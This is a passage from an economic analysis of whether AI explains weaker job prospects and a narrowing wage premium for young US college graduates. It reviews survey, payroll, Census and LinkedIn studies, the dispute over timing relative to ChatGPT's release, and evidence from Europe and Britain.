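College graduates' exit rate from unemployment fell by almost 10 points, which lengthened their average spell from about 2.1 months to 2.7. Nothing else in the table changed much. If their exit rate had stayed at 47%, their implied unemployment rate would now be 3.9%, so slower exits account for about five-sixths of the rise in that rate.

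The gap calculated with the formula narrows only from 5.0 points to 3.7, though, and the measured gap is 2.5. Some mismatch is normal, because people drop out of the survey between interviews and interviewers misrecord some answers. But the mismatch means these exit rates explain only about half of the narrowing.

People can leave unemployment by finding a job or by giving up the search. Cline and Kaymak separate the two and find that the rate of giving up rose in parallel for college and high-school graduates. The job-finding rate was higher for college graduates until 2000, but their rate then declined steadily and met the high-school rate around 2019.

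College graduates still keep their jobs longer than high-school graduates do, and they become unemployed at about half the rate. That rate counts people who start looking for work after leaving education as well as people who lose a job.

Cline and Kaymak argue that AI cannot explain a decline that began two decades before ChatGPT. They also doubt that the tight labour market after the pandemic explains the convergence, since it should have raised the high-school job-finding rate instead of lowering the college one. They connect the decline to weaker long-run growth in demand for graduates, which they found in their earlier work on the wage premium. Their argument does not rule out a recent contribution from AI, and Kaymak says in the Cleveland Fed's *College Degrees and the Labor Market* (2026) that AI might have helped to speed up the decline.

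Part of the narrowing may also come from young people without degrees who are no longer looking for work. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* reports that the share of young non-graduates in the labour force fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points for young college graduates. If 800 of 1,000 non-graduates are in the labour force and 64 of them are unemployed, the unemployment rate is 8%. If 26 fewer people are in the labour force, including 10 who would otherwise have been unemployed, the rate is 7%, even though nobody has found a job. This can happen even if unemployed people give up no more often than before, because some people never start looking.

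### Recent graduates and all workers

News reports about graduate unemployment mostly use a New York Fed series that defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was about 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 5.2%, its lowest level in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The official national rate was 4.2% in September 2026 (SparkyData, *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap*, 2026). The New York Fed's own figures for June were 5.7% for recent graduates and 4.1% for all workers (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026).

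Recent graduates still have a lower unemployment rate than people of the same age who stopped at high school. The gap was 2.5 percentage points in Cline and Kaymak's figures for the year to July 2025.

The fall in unemployment to 5.2% may be less encouraging than it seems, because the share of employed recent graduates in jobs that typically don't require a degree edged up to 42.5% over the same quarter. The New York Fed calls this share underemployment. A graduate who stops looking for work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop lowers the unemployment rate and raises underemployment.

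Recent graduates' unemployment rate first moved persistently above the rate for all workers in 2018. Money, a personal-finance publication, found that it had been lower, often by a lot, in every earlier year back to 1996. Employ America, a research group, finds that recent graduates were doing worse than other workers just before the pandemic and again from early 2021, after which the gap grew. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, dates the divergence to about April 2022. His date is later because it marks when the gap between the two rates began to widen, not when they first crossed. All of these dates precede ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

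Comparing new graduates' unemployment rate with that of all workers is a poor measure of what a degree is worth, because "all workers" includes people with decades of experience, many of them graduates. The average rate can also fall when more of the workforce has a degree. Suppose that unemployment among experienced workers is 5% for non-graduates and 2.5% for graduates. If the graduate share rises from 30% to 45%, the average drops from 4.25% to about 3.9%. New graduates with a rate of 4% would go from below average to above it, even though no group's unemployment rate had changed.

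Comparing graduates with non-graduates of the same age removes the difference in experience and gives a rough test of AI's role. *Class of 2026* (2026), a series of posts from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, reports that young college graduates score 1.00 on an index of AI exposure that combines six earlier studies, compared with −0.61 for young people without degrees. If AI were driving up unemployment, unemployment should have risen faster among the graduates, but it rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years.

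EPI's explanation is that employers are hiring less while workers are staying in their jobs. It finds low hiring rates across industries, including those that employ few graduates. This hurts anyone looking for a first job, with or without a degree. But similar increases in unemployment among young graduates and non-graduates could have different causes. Young non-graduates normally suffer more when the job market weakens, so if graduates are now suffering equally, something may be hurting them in particular.

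### The summer of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most recent direct test. It uses CPS data on people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled in education. It covers only June, July and August, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is almost 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu argue that 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for its effects on this group to be visible.

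TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports that unemployment in this group was 7.3% in summer 2026. That was up from 6.3% in summer 2022 but down from 7.8% in summer 2024. These figures are well above the New York Fed's because they cover younger people and only the worst months of the year.

Fairlie and Wu use difference-in-differences to compare the change in recent graduates' unemployment in 2026 with the change in two other groups. College graduates aged 30 to 49 should share any shock to educated workers in general, and people aged 22 to 25 without degrees should share any shock to young people. Relative to the previous four summers, recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly more than either group's.

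The official unemployment rate could understate joblessness among graduates, because it generally counts only people who have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. Fairlie and Wu therefore add graduates who say they want a job but aren't searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". If 73 out of 1,000 people in the labour force are unemployed and another 20 people are sidelined, including them raises the rate from 7.3% to 9.1% (93 out of 1,020). The wider definition also adds nearly 2 percentage points in the survey data. But it added about as much in earlier summers, so the wider rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

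They also check whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to how easily people can do its work remotely, and find some evidence of a link with remote work. This fits a New York Fed study by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues, who argue that employers avoid hiring beginners into remote teams because beginners are hard to train from a distance. CBS News reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025. The Daily Upside reports that remote work explains 64% of that rise, or about 0.4 percentage points.

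However, new graduates are hard to study by occupation. The CPS records an unemployed person's last job, so someone who has never worked has no recorded occupation, and a would-be analyst who waited tables as a student counts as a waiter. Jobs that people can do remotely also tend to be exposed to AI, which makes it hard to separate remote work and AI as explanations.

### How large an effect the survey could miss

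Survey estimates for small groups are noisy. Unemployment among graduates aged 20 to 24 was 9.7% in September 2025, up from 6.8% a year earlier, according to official figures reported by HR Dive. The New York Fed's rate for its larger group of graduates averaged only 5.3% that quarter.

The standard error of an unemployment rate measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. For a rate p, it is roughly √[p(1 − p)/n], where n is the number of independent people in the sample. Suppose each summer's data contain the equivalent of 2,500 recent graduates and 5,000 non-graduates of the same age, with unemployment rates of 7.3% and 8%. The table shows how large a change would have to be to count as significant in a conventional test.

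| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in 2026 against their average over four earlier summers | 0.58 points | 1.1 points |
| The same change, relative to young non-graduates | 0.72 points | 1.4 points |

With samples of this size, a true relative increase of 1 point would produce a statistically significant result only about 28% of the time. The increase would have to be about 2 points to produce one 80% of the time. Doubling the samples would lower that threshold by about 30%, while unrelated swings from one summer to the next would raise it.

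If AI raised graduates' unemployment rate by 1 percentage point, that would matter, since it would account for about one in seven unemployed graduates. The loss of suitable jobs could also be much larger than the rise in unemployment. If AI eliminated 6% of the jobs that recent graduates would otherwise have, but four-fifths of those affected took other work or returned to education, unemployment would rise by only about 1.2 points. Household surveys can therefore miss a problem even when payroll records show less hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

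The choice of base years makes a gradual effect even harder to detect. Suppose AI added nothing to graduates' unemployment rate in 2022 and then an extra 0.4 percentage points each year, reaching 1.6 points in 2026. The effect would average 0.6 points over the four summers from 2022 to 2025, so comparing 2026 with that average would show an increase of only 1.0 point. The comparison with non-graduates could also hide an effect. If graduates who can't find professional work take jobs that non-graduates would have had, unemployment would rise in both groups.

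A sudden crisis would be easier to see in the data. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, who worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. Those graduates had a lower unemployment rate than graduates two years earlier, and a jump of 3 or 4 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

### Job-finding in exposed occupations

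In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) find clearer signs of an effect by following workers of all ages as they move between jobs and unemployment. The two Federal Reserve Board economists score each person in the CPS on AI exposure, based on occupation, and on AI adoption, based on how many job advertisements ask for AI skills. Workers with high scores on both still have lower unemployment than workers with low scores, because they are less likely to lose their jobs.

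Since the arrival of language models, however, unemployment has risen more among these highly exposed workers than in other groups. Their job-finding rate and their rate of moving directly between employers also fell further. Job losses differed little between the groups. The number of vacancies per job seeker has stayed below its pre-pandemic level for highly exposed workers but has mostly recovered for those with low exposure.

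Cline and Kaymak also found slower job-finding and stable job loss among young graduates, although they trace this pattern back to 2000. Azar and colleagues present evidence that workers in exposed jobs switch employers less often, which is consistent with this pattern.

Some of this could reflect a slump in the industries that use AI most. Ahn and Carollo therefore estimate each person's chance of finding a job, accounting for industry, month and the number of vacancies per job seeker. These chances have become more unequal since the end of 2022, and AI exposure and adoption explain most of the increase in inequality. This makes an industry-wide slump a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out other shocks to the same occupations. Ahn and Carollo suggest that firms may be holding back on hiring because they are unsure about the economy and what AI can do.

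Ahn and Carollo's result also conflicts with a review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, which reports that unemployment is not rising faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in other occupations. The difference may arise because their most affected group is narrower, since it is defined by AI adoption as well as exposure.

Ahn and Carollo's findings and Fairlie and Wu's could both be right. Ahn and Carollo measure changes since language models arrived, whereas Fairlie and Wu ask whether 2026 was worse than the four years before it. If job-finding in exposed occupations weakened in 2023 and stayed weak, the decline would appear in the first comparison but mostly not in the second. A fall in job-finding among experienced workers would also be absent from data on people aged 22 to 25.

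The effect on total unemployment is small. Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains after the effects of the business cycle fade, by about 0.2 percentage points. A separate calculation, based on the growing inequality in people's chances of finding work, gives 0.1 to 0.15 points. If 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month and 33% of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at 4.3%. Lowering the job-finding rate to 31.5% raises unemployment by 0.2 points.

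By mid-2026, Ahn and Carollo saw signs of recovery in job-finding and job-switching among the workers most exposed to AI. Because AI was still getting better at these workers' tasks, a lasting recovery would support the view that employers had been hesitating over whom to hire.

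## Payroll and graduate records of first jobs

The CPS surveys too few new graduates to detect a moderate effect of AI on their jobs. Payroll and government employment records, which cover millions of workers, show a clearer change. Since late 2022, employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations and industries most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused, partly because some of it began before ChatGPT's release.

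### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The study follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into fifths by their score on the Eloundou index.

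Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025.

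Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones. The 19% therefore does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. It also overstates how many jobs disappeared, since a young person who takes a warehouse job instead of an office job lowers employment in the more exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones, and both changes widen the gap between the two groups.

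Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The table shows how employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018. The last column compares occupations with similar shares of college graduates.

| Age | Relative change | With the education control |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9% | −9.1% |
| 26–30 | −4.8% | −4.5% |
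| 31–34 | −1.4% | −1.5% |
| 35–40 | +0.1% | +1.3% |
| 41–49 | +3.1% | 0.0% |
| 50 and over | −0.9% | −2.9% |

Only the figures for the youngest group are distinguishable from zero, and the second of them only by a lenient test.

The gap comes from hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

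The losses also depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's score for handing over tasks was associated with a 9.8% fall in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds. The score for working with the model had no clear relation to young people's employment, and was associated with growth of 2.4% among workers aged 41 to 49. This is their best evidence that AI played a part, because there is no obvious reason for an ordinary hiring slump to affect occupations differently depending on how people use AI in them. However, it relies on usage records, which Yin and Ogut showed partly reflect who uses Claude.

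In ADP's payroll records, real starting salaries for young new hires have no obvious relation to a job's exposure to AI. This conflicts with the large fall in starting pay that Azar and colleagues report. ADP's figures are actual salaries, not estimates, but they leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### What the education control removes

Controlling for education halves the loss for the youngest workers. In the data that start in 2021, it cuts the loss from 19.3% to 5.9%, and the remaining loss could be due to chance. No other control that Brynjolfsson and colleagues try has nearly as large an effect, and it is hard to say whether the estimate is better with or without the education control.

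Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the two estimates, about 18% and 9%, as the ends of a range because the education control could remove losses that AI caused as well as losses it didn't. Suppose pandemic school closures left graduates less prepared for work, and employers hired fewer of them in every occupation. Exposed occupations would lose young workers simply because they employ many graduates, and the control would correctly remove that loss. But suppose instead that AI is good at the kind of work college teaches, and that it cut young employment by 18% in occupations where most workers have degrees and not at all elsewhere. Comparing only occupations with the same share of graduates would then show no effect, even though AI had caused the whole loss.

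Splitting the occupations by education gives mixed evidence. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made little difference, which fits a general problem with graduates. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. A decline in the quality of graduates can't easily explain that. The comparison among graduate occupations is limited because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%.

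### Whether the payroll sample is typical

ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues check their results against the Census Bureau's large annual survey, the American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2% relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but by only 2.2% in the survey, which is within the margin of error.

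The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the relative falls were 23.1% and 21.3%. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations gained 24.5% on unexposed ones in the survey but lost 7.4% in the payroll data. New population weights in the 2024 survey may explain part of the difference, since the survey's overall gap roughly doubles, to 4.7%, when the counts are unweighted. The loss of entry-level jobs in white-collar industries is therefore well supported, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

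Government records that match workers to employers show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) sorts combinations of industry and state by exposure to AI and finds that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped immediately. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by jobs, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer jobs. For example, if an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 300 a year, and later has 880 and hires 264, its hiring rate is 30% both times, even though it hired 12% fewer people.

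### Graduates of exposed majors

*Graduating into Disruption*, by Orr, Tucker and Warren of the Census Bureau, links graduation records, including each person's major, to records of employment and earnings in any kind of work. The linked records therefore include graduates whom a count by occupation or industry would miss because they ended up in another kind of work.

Orr and colleagues score each major by averaging the AI exposure of the occupations its recent graduates held before ChatGPT's release, weighted by the number of graduates in each. If 60% of a major's graduates went into occupations with a score of 0.7 and 40% into occupations with a score of 0.2, the major scores 0.5. They rank the majors in ten groups and keep the ranking fixed, so a major doesn't look less exposed if more of its graduates later take shop jobs. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are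 among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education are among the least, according to *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026).

After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the tenth of majors most exposed to AI became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell 13%. Palmer reports that about half the earnings loss came from lower pay within the industries that employ these graduates. The rest came from a shift into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. Graduates who make that shift count as employed, which may help explain why Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment in summer 2026.

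The earnings figure leaves out graduates with no job, so the average loss per graduate is larger. Suppose 80% of a class used to find work immediately and earned $12,000 a quarter. If 75% now do so and earn 13% less, average earnings across the whole class fall 18%, from $9,600 to $7,830.

Orr and colleagues measure exposure in four ways, including how much time AI could save and how much people actually use Claude for the tasks, and the result does not depend on any one of them. McClure (2026), in *Graduation Disruption*, plots the results for individual majors and finds that higher exposure generally goes with worse outcomes by all four measures. Some majors did worse for other reasons, however. Employment fell among graduates in intercultural and international studies, which is not a highly exposed field.

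The losses shrink as graduates get further from college. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes Orr and colleagues' finding that people who graduated after ChatGPT's release change jobs more often, which would fit taking a poor first job and then moving up. But graduates of the most exposed majors had not fully caught up by the end of the data. Hill also notes that this group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT. Simply comparing earnings before and after its release could therefore overstate AI's effect.

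### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

In their study of seniority, Hosseini and Lichtinger identify employers that use AI by searching almost 200 million job advertisements for "integrator" roles, whose holders build generative AI into a firm's work or run it there. They then use a language model to check whether each advertisement that mentions generative AI is for an integrator role. By March 2025, 10,433 of 281,000 firms (3.7%) had advertised at least one such job. These firms accounted for about 16% of employment.

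Junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than the trend at the other firms implied. Senior employment kept growing as before.

Adopting firms might have been in trouble for some other reason, so Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, then compare that difference with the same difference at non-adopting firms. A drop in a firm's sales that affects both ranks equally cancels out. The loss of junior jobs is again about 9%. Within adopting firms, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do became less common in these firms' job ads for juniors, with no similar change for seniors.

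As in the payroll data, junior employment fell because firms slowed hiring. Juniors at adopting firms also became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted, but both changes were smaller than the fall in hiring. Employment fell most for juniors from mid-ranked universities and less for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

The speed of the decline is puzzling because it began in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped filling jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they can't test this explanation directly. If employers expected too much of AI, the loss could prove temporary. But there is some evidence against this explanation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* cites an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar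 work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

The direct effect on the national job market would be modest. If juniors make up the same share of staff at adopting firms as elsewhere, a 9% loss of junior jobs at firms with 16% of employment is about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the data. The true loss would be smaller if the people these firms turned away found similar jobs elsewhere, and larger if firms that never advertised an integrator role also used AI to replace juniors.

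### The dispute over timing

Morgan Frank and four co-authors make the main case against AI as the cause in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which they circulated in January 2026 and revised in October. They use unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation is claiming benefits. Workers in AI-exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim. Frank and colleagues find that this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and vanished in some later quarters. The risk in exposed occupations rose before the release and levelled off afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if the spread of AI had caused the rise.

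A similar pattern appears among new graduates in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The class of 2021 was already entering jobs highly exposed to AI at a lower rate than earlier classes, and the gap opened before November 2022.

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, raise a related objection. According to The Economist, they found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the fall began before ChatGPT's release. If AI mainly replaces beginners, demand for senior workers should have held up better.

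Unemployment claims are a poor test of an effect that works through hiring. People who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits, and the payroll data show no rise in departures that would push up claims. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the claims data miss many new graduates, so they turn to LinkedIn. The LinkedIn result is harder to dismiss because it measures entry into jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged early but argue that the first part of the decline was a return to normal. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers kept their jobs and others lost theirs. It has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its old level by November 2022 and then dropping another 17 points. If the decline had only been the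 end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped in late 2022, but it was still going in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

Their figures also show that the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and 0.4 points a month from then to June 2026. Attributing the later decline to AI therefore means assuming that the first decline would have ended by itself and that something new then took over. That is plausible, but the timing alone can't prove it.

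Other studies do find a break around the release date. Tucker's data show a sudden drop in hiring of young workers compared with older workers in the same industries, although some trends had shifted at the start of the pandemic. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment, but not the rapid fall in hiring. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in line with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022.

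The evidence on senior advertisements is compatible with the payroll data, because an equal cut in hiring reduces the number of young workers far more than the number of older ones. For example, an office occupation that people enter at 22 might have 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25. Each year 250 of them turn 26 and 250 new graduates replace them. If hiring falls by 20%, only 200 arrive each year, and after four years the group has shrunk to 800. In a trade that people enter at 18, new 22-year-olds started work four years earlier, so the same cut takes four years to reach this age group. The resulting 20% gap between the two occupations is about as large as the one in the payroll data, even though employers cut hiring equally in both and AI played no part.

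Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to this argument by looking at groups in which people enter exposed and unexposed jobs at more similar ages. They find a similar divergence in occupations that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the younger sample is small and volatile. This suggests that the age at which people start work is not the whole explanation, but does not show how much of the 19% gap age accounts for.

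Using university syllabi, Frank and colleagues find that graduates whose courses covered more material that language models can handle found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release and had higher starting pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. This seems to contradict the Census study, but the pay comparison leaves out graduates who ended up in restaurants and shops, whom Orr and colleagues include. Graduates who still get into exposed occupations could be doing well while fewer of their classmates get in.

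### What weaker first jobs do to the premium

New graduates are too small a group to have caused much of the fall in the premium since 2022. If graduates work for 40 years and every class is the same size, the classes of 2023 to 2026 make up a tenth of all working graduates. If the most exposed tenth of majors produces a tenth of those new graduates, the people with the largest losses are 1% of all working graduates. A 13% pay loss (13.9 log points) for that 1% would lower graduates' average log pay by 0.14 points, compared with the 5.1-point fall in the premium that Azar and colleagues report. Even if every graduate in all four classes had lost 13%, the premium would have fallen by only 1.4 points.

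Many measures of the premium would not yet show even that. The official medians and the series by Bengali and colleagues exclude people under 25, and someone who graduated at 22 in 2023 turned 25 in 2026. Before 2026, those figures therefore included almost nobody who had graduated at the usual age after ChatGPT's release. The small number of young workers affected also limits the effect on unemployment. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Dallas Fed, calculate that if every job lost by young workers in the most exposed occupations had left someone unemployed, the national rate would have risen by 0.1 percentage points.

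Measures that include people under 25 can also hide the damage, because graduates' average pay rises when it includes fewer low-paid beginners. Adjusting for age removes most of this distortion.

AI may also hurt young people without degrees, the group graduates are compared with. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have highly exposed jobs, and young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations, even those where few workers have degrees. If AI closes off office work to both groups, both could do worse while the gap between them stays the same. Competition from college graduates who take jobs in shops and restaurants could also hold down high-school graduates' pay.

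Losses among computing and engineering graduates would mostly narrow pay gaps between graduates. The degrees most exposed to AI lead to the highest wages, according to *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, by the Washington think tank EIG. McClure finds that computing graduates still earn more than most other graduates early in their careers, despite the recent losses. A 13% pay cut would leave many of them well ahead of the average graduate, and further ahead of people who stopped at high school.

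The effect on the premium could grow if the losses last. Each new class replaces about one-fortieth of working graduates, so a permanent 13% loss for a tenth of every class would lower the premium by only about 0.35 log points over ten years. If half of every class had the same loss, the premium would fall by 1.7 log points. It would fall further if graduates missed out on the professional jobs in which Deming found that pay keeps rising for decades. So far, the partial recovery in the Census data suggests that much of the initial loss fades.

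Students' choices of major could also lower the premium. Undergraduate enrolment in computer science was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier (Gioino, 2026, *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*). If students who would have studied computing choose majors that pay less, graduates' average pay will fall even if employers pay each major the same as before.

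## Evidence from other countries

Chatbots reached most rich countries at about the same time, in late 2022, but these countries differ in how fast their universities grew and how well they protect the wages of low-paid workers. If AI were a main cause of a weaker college premium, premiums should have weakened in many countries after 2022 and not much before. In Europe, the premium had already fallen a long way in several countries by 2019. Evidence on the years since then comes from only a few countries, and each study measures something different.

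### Rising education and stable returns

A larger supply of educated workers does not always reduce the wage gain from education. Between 1960 and 2010, average schooling worldwide rose from about three years to nine, yet the wage gain from another year of schooling showed no downward trend. It dipped between 1965 and 1975 and then recovered. In *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups*, Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2024) infer from this that the elasticity of substitution between education groups is high. The Cleveland Fed uses this high elasticity.

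Comparing countries gives the same impression. In the 60 countries that Bils and colleagues could follow over time, returns to schooling did not fall faster where the supply of educated workers grew faster. In the fifth of countries where that supply grew fastest, the return to a year of schooling rose slightly, by 0.08 percentage points a year.

But little of this expansion involved college. In a wider sample of 104 countries, only 8% of people aged 25 to 54 had any college education in 2010, up from 3% in 1965. The worldwide record is therefore a weak guide to rich countries. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 48% of young adults now complete some form of higher education, up from 27% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Educational attainment at an all time high* (2025). The OECD's *How does the earnings advantage of tertiary-educated workers evolve across generations* finds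 that graduates' earnings advantage shrank in many countries as higher education expanded, and that it is largest where few adults have a degree.

### Europe before ChatGPT

*Working in an Immaterial World* (O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi, 2026) compares graduates' pay with everyone else's in eight countries. The table shows averages across 17 industries, converted from log points to percentages.

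| Country | Premium, 1995–2005 | Premium, 2006–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 101% | 58% |
| Italy | 83% | 46% |
| France | 57% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 70% | 63% |
| Spain | 52% | 48% |
| Finland | 43% | 41% |
| Germany | 75% | 75% |
| United States | 72% | 74% |

The average premium across the eight countries fell from 72% in 2000 to about 50% in 2019. Over the whole period, the share of workers with a degree rose from just under 25% to nearly 40%, and O'Mahony and colleagues consider this the main cause of the fall. They find that investment in computers and software still raised graduates' relative pay, but not by enough to offset the larger supply of graduates. Most accounts of the plateau in the American premium instead attribute it to slower growth in demand for graduates.

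The premium may have fallen less in the Netherlands and Italy than the table shows. The database divides workers by education only from 2008 onward, so O'Mahony and colleagues joined it to older releases, and a mismatch between the two could look like a drop in the premium. None of the other European premiums in the table rose. The premium can evidently fall without generative AI.

Japan's earnings premium was 52% in 2015, compared with 74% in the United States, 56% on average across the OECD and 41% in South Korea, according to Our World in Data's *Earnings of tertiary-educated workers relative to workers with upper-secondary education, 2015*. Japan's figure could be explained by a plentiful supply of graduates, weak demand for them or the way Japanese employers set pay. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking Japanese wages and graduate numbers over time.

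### Britain's two answers

In Britain, the premium has either fallen a good deal or hardly changed, depending on the comparison group. The Department for Education's *Graduate labour market statistics* cover full-time workers aged 16 to 64 in England and compare people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree with less qualified people.

| Year | Graduates' median salary | Non-graduates' median salary | Gap |
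|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | £30,000 | £19,500 | 54% |
| 2019 | £34,000 | £24,000 | 42% |
| 2023 | £40,000 | £29,500 | 36% |
| 2024 | £42,000 | £30,500 | 38% |

The Department rounds salaries and changes in salaries to the nearest £500, and most of the earlier figures here were calculated by subtracting the changes from the salaries, so the gaps could be off by a few percentage points. The small rise in 2024 could therefore be due to rounding. The longer fall is too large to be due to rounding, and about three-quarters of it, measured in log points, came before 2019.

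After inflation, graduates' median salary was about 12% lower in 2024 than in 2007, while non-graduates' was roughly the same. In the United States, by contrast, college graduates' median pay has kept up with prices since 2022, and high-school graduates' pay has risen faster than prices.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies finds no such fall in Britain when it compares people of the same age across generations. The share of 25-to-29-year-olds with degrees rose from 13% in 1993 to 41% in 2015, but their premium over people who left school with GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, stayed the same. Richard Blundell and co-authors, whose work O'Mahony and colleagues review, suggest that British firms responded to the growing supply of graduates by giving employees more responsibility, which created more work for graduates.

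The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *New estimates of the impact of undergraduate degrees on lifetime earnings* extends this with school, university and tax records up to 2023–24. It compares people who started a degree by age 21 with people who had the grades for university but didn't go, and adjusts for background and exam results. The share starting a degree rose from 32% of pupils who took GCSEs in 2002 to 42% of those who took them in 2013, but the adjusted return at each age early in their careers held steady.

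Neil O'Brien, a Conservative politician, objects that the institute's headline lifetime figures describe people who left university around 2007, and argues that the expansion of higher education has lowered the premium since. This is a fair criticism of applying those figures to today's students, but the comparison of later year groups answers much of it. However, that comparison includes nobody who entered the job market after ChatGPT's release, because pupils who took GCSEs in 2013 would normally have graduated in 2018.

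The two British results can both be right if pay rose mainly among non-graduates with few qualifications, whom the institute leaves out. Suppose graduates earn £40,000, non-graduates with similarly good grades earn £32,000, and an equal number of other non-graduates earn £24,000. Graduates then earn 43% more than the non-graduate average of £28,000. If pay for the lowest-paid group rises to £28,000, that gap falls to 33%, but graduates still earn 25% more than non-graduates with similar grades.

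A rising minimum wage could produce that kind of raise. The Policy Institute's *Are universities still worth it?* (2025) attributes non-graduates' gains to it, and *University still pays off* describes small law firms that pay newly qualified solicitors barely more than the minimum. But the median full-time non-graduate earns well above the minimum wage, so raising it narrows the official gap only if employers also raise pay further up the scale. The rising minimum may have kept non-graduates' pay from falling behind inflation, but it doesn't explain why graduates' pay fell behind.

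Official British data show little sign that AI had hurt young graduates in particular by 2024. Unemployment among graduates aged 21 to 30 fell by 0.1 percentage points that year, while unemployment among non-graduates of the same age rose from 7.0% to 8.1%. For all ages, the gap in employment rates between graduates and non-graduates reached a record 19.6 percentage points, according to Times Higher Education's *Graduate employment gap at record level in under-fire statistics* (2025). These figures come from a survey with a falling response rate, and the Department has since discontinued the series. In the tax records that replace it, graduates five years out of university earned a median of £33,000 in 2023–24, 2.3% more in real terms than a year earlier (Times Higher Education's *Graduates out-earn peers with same GCSEs but no degree* (2026)).

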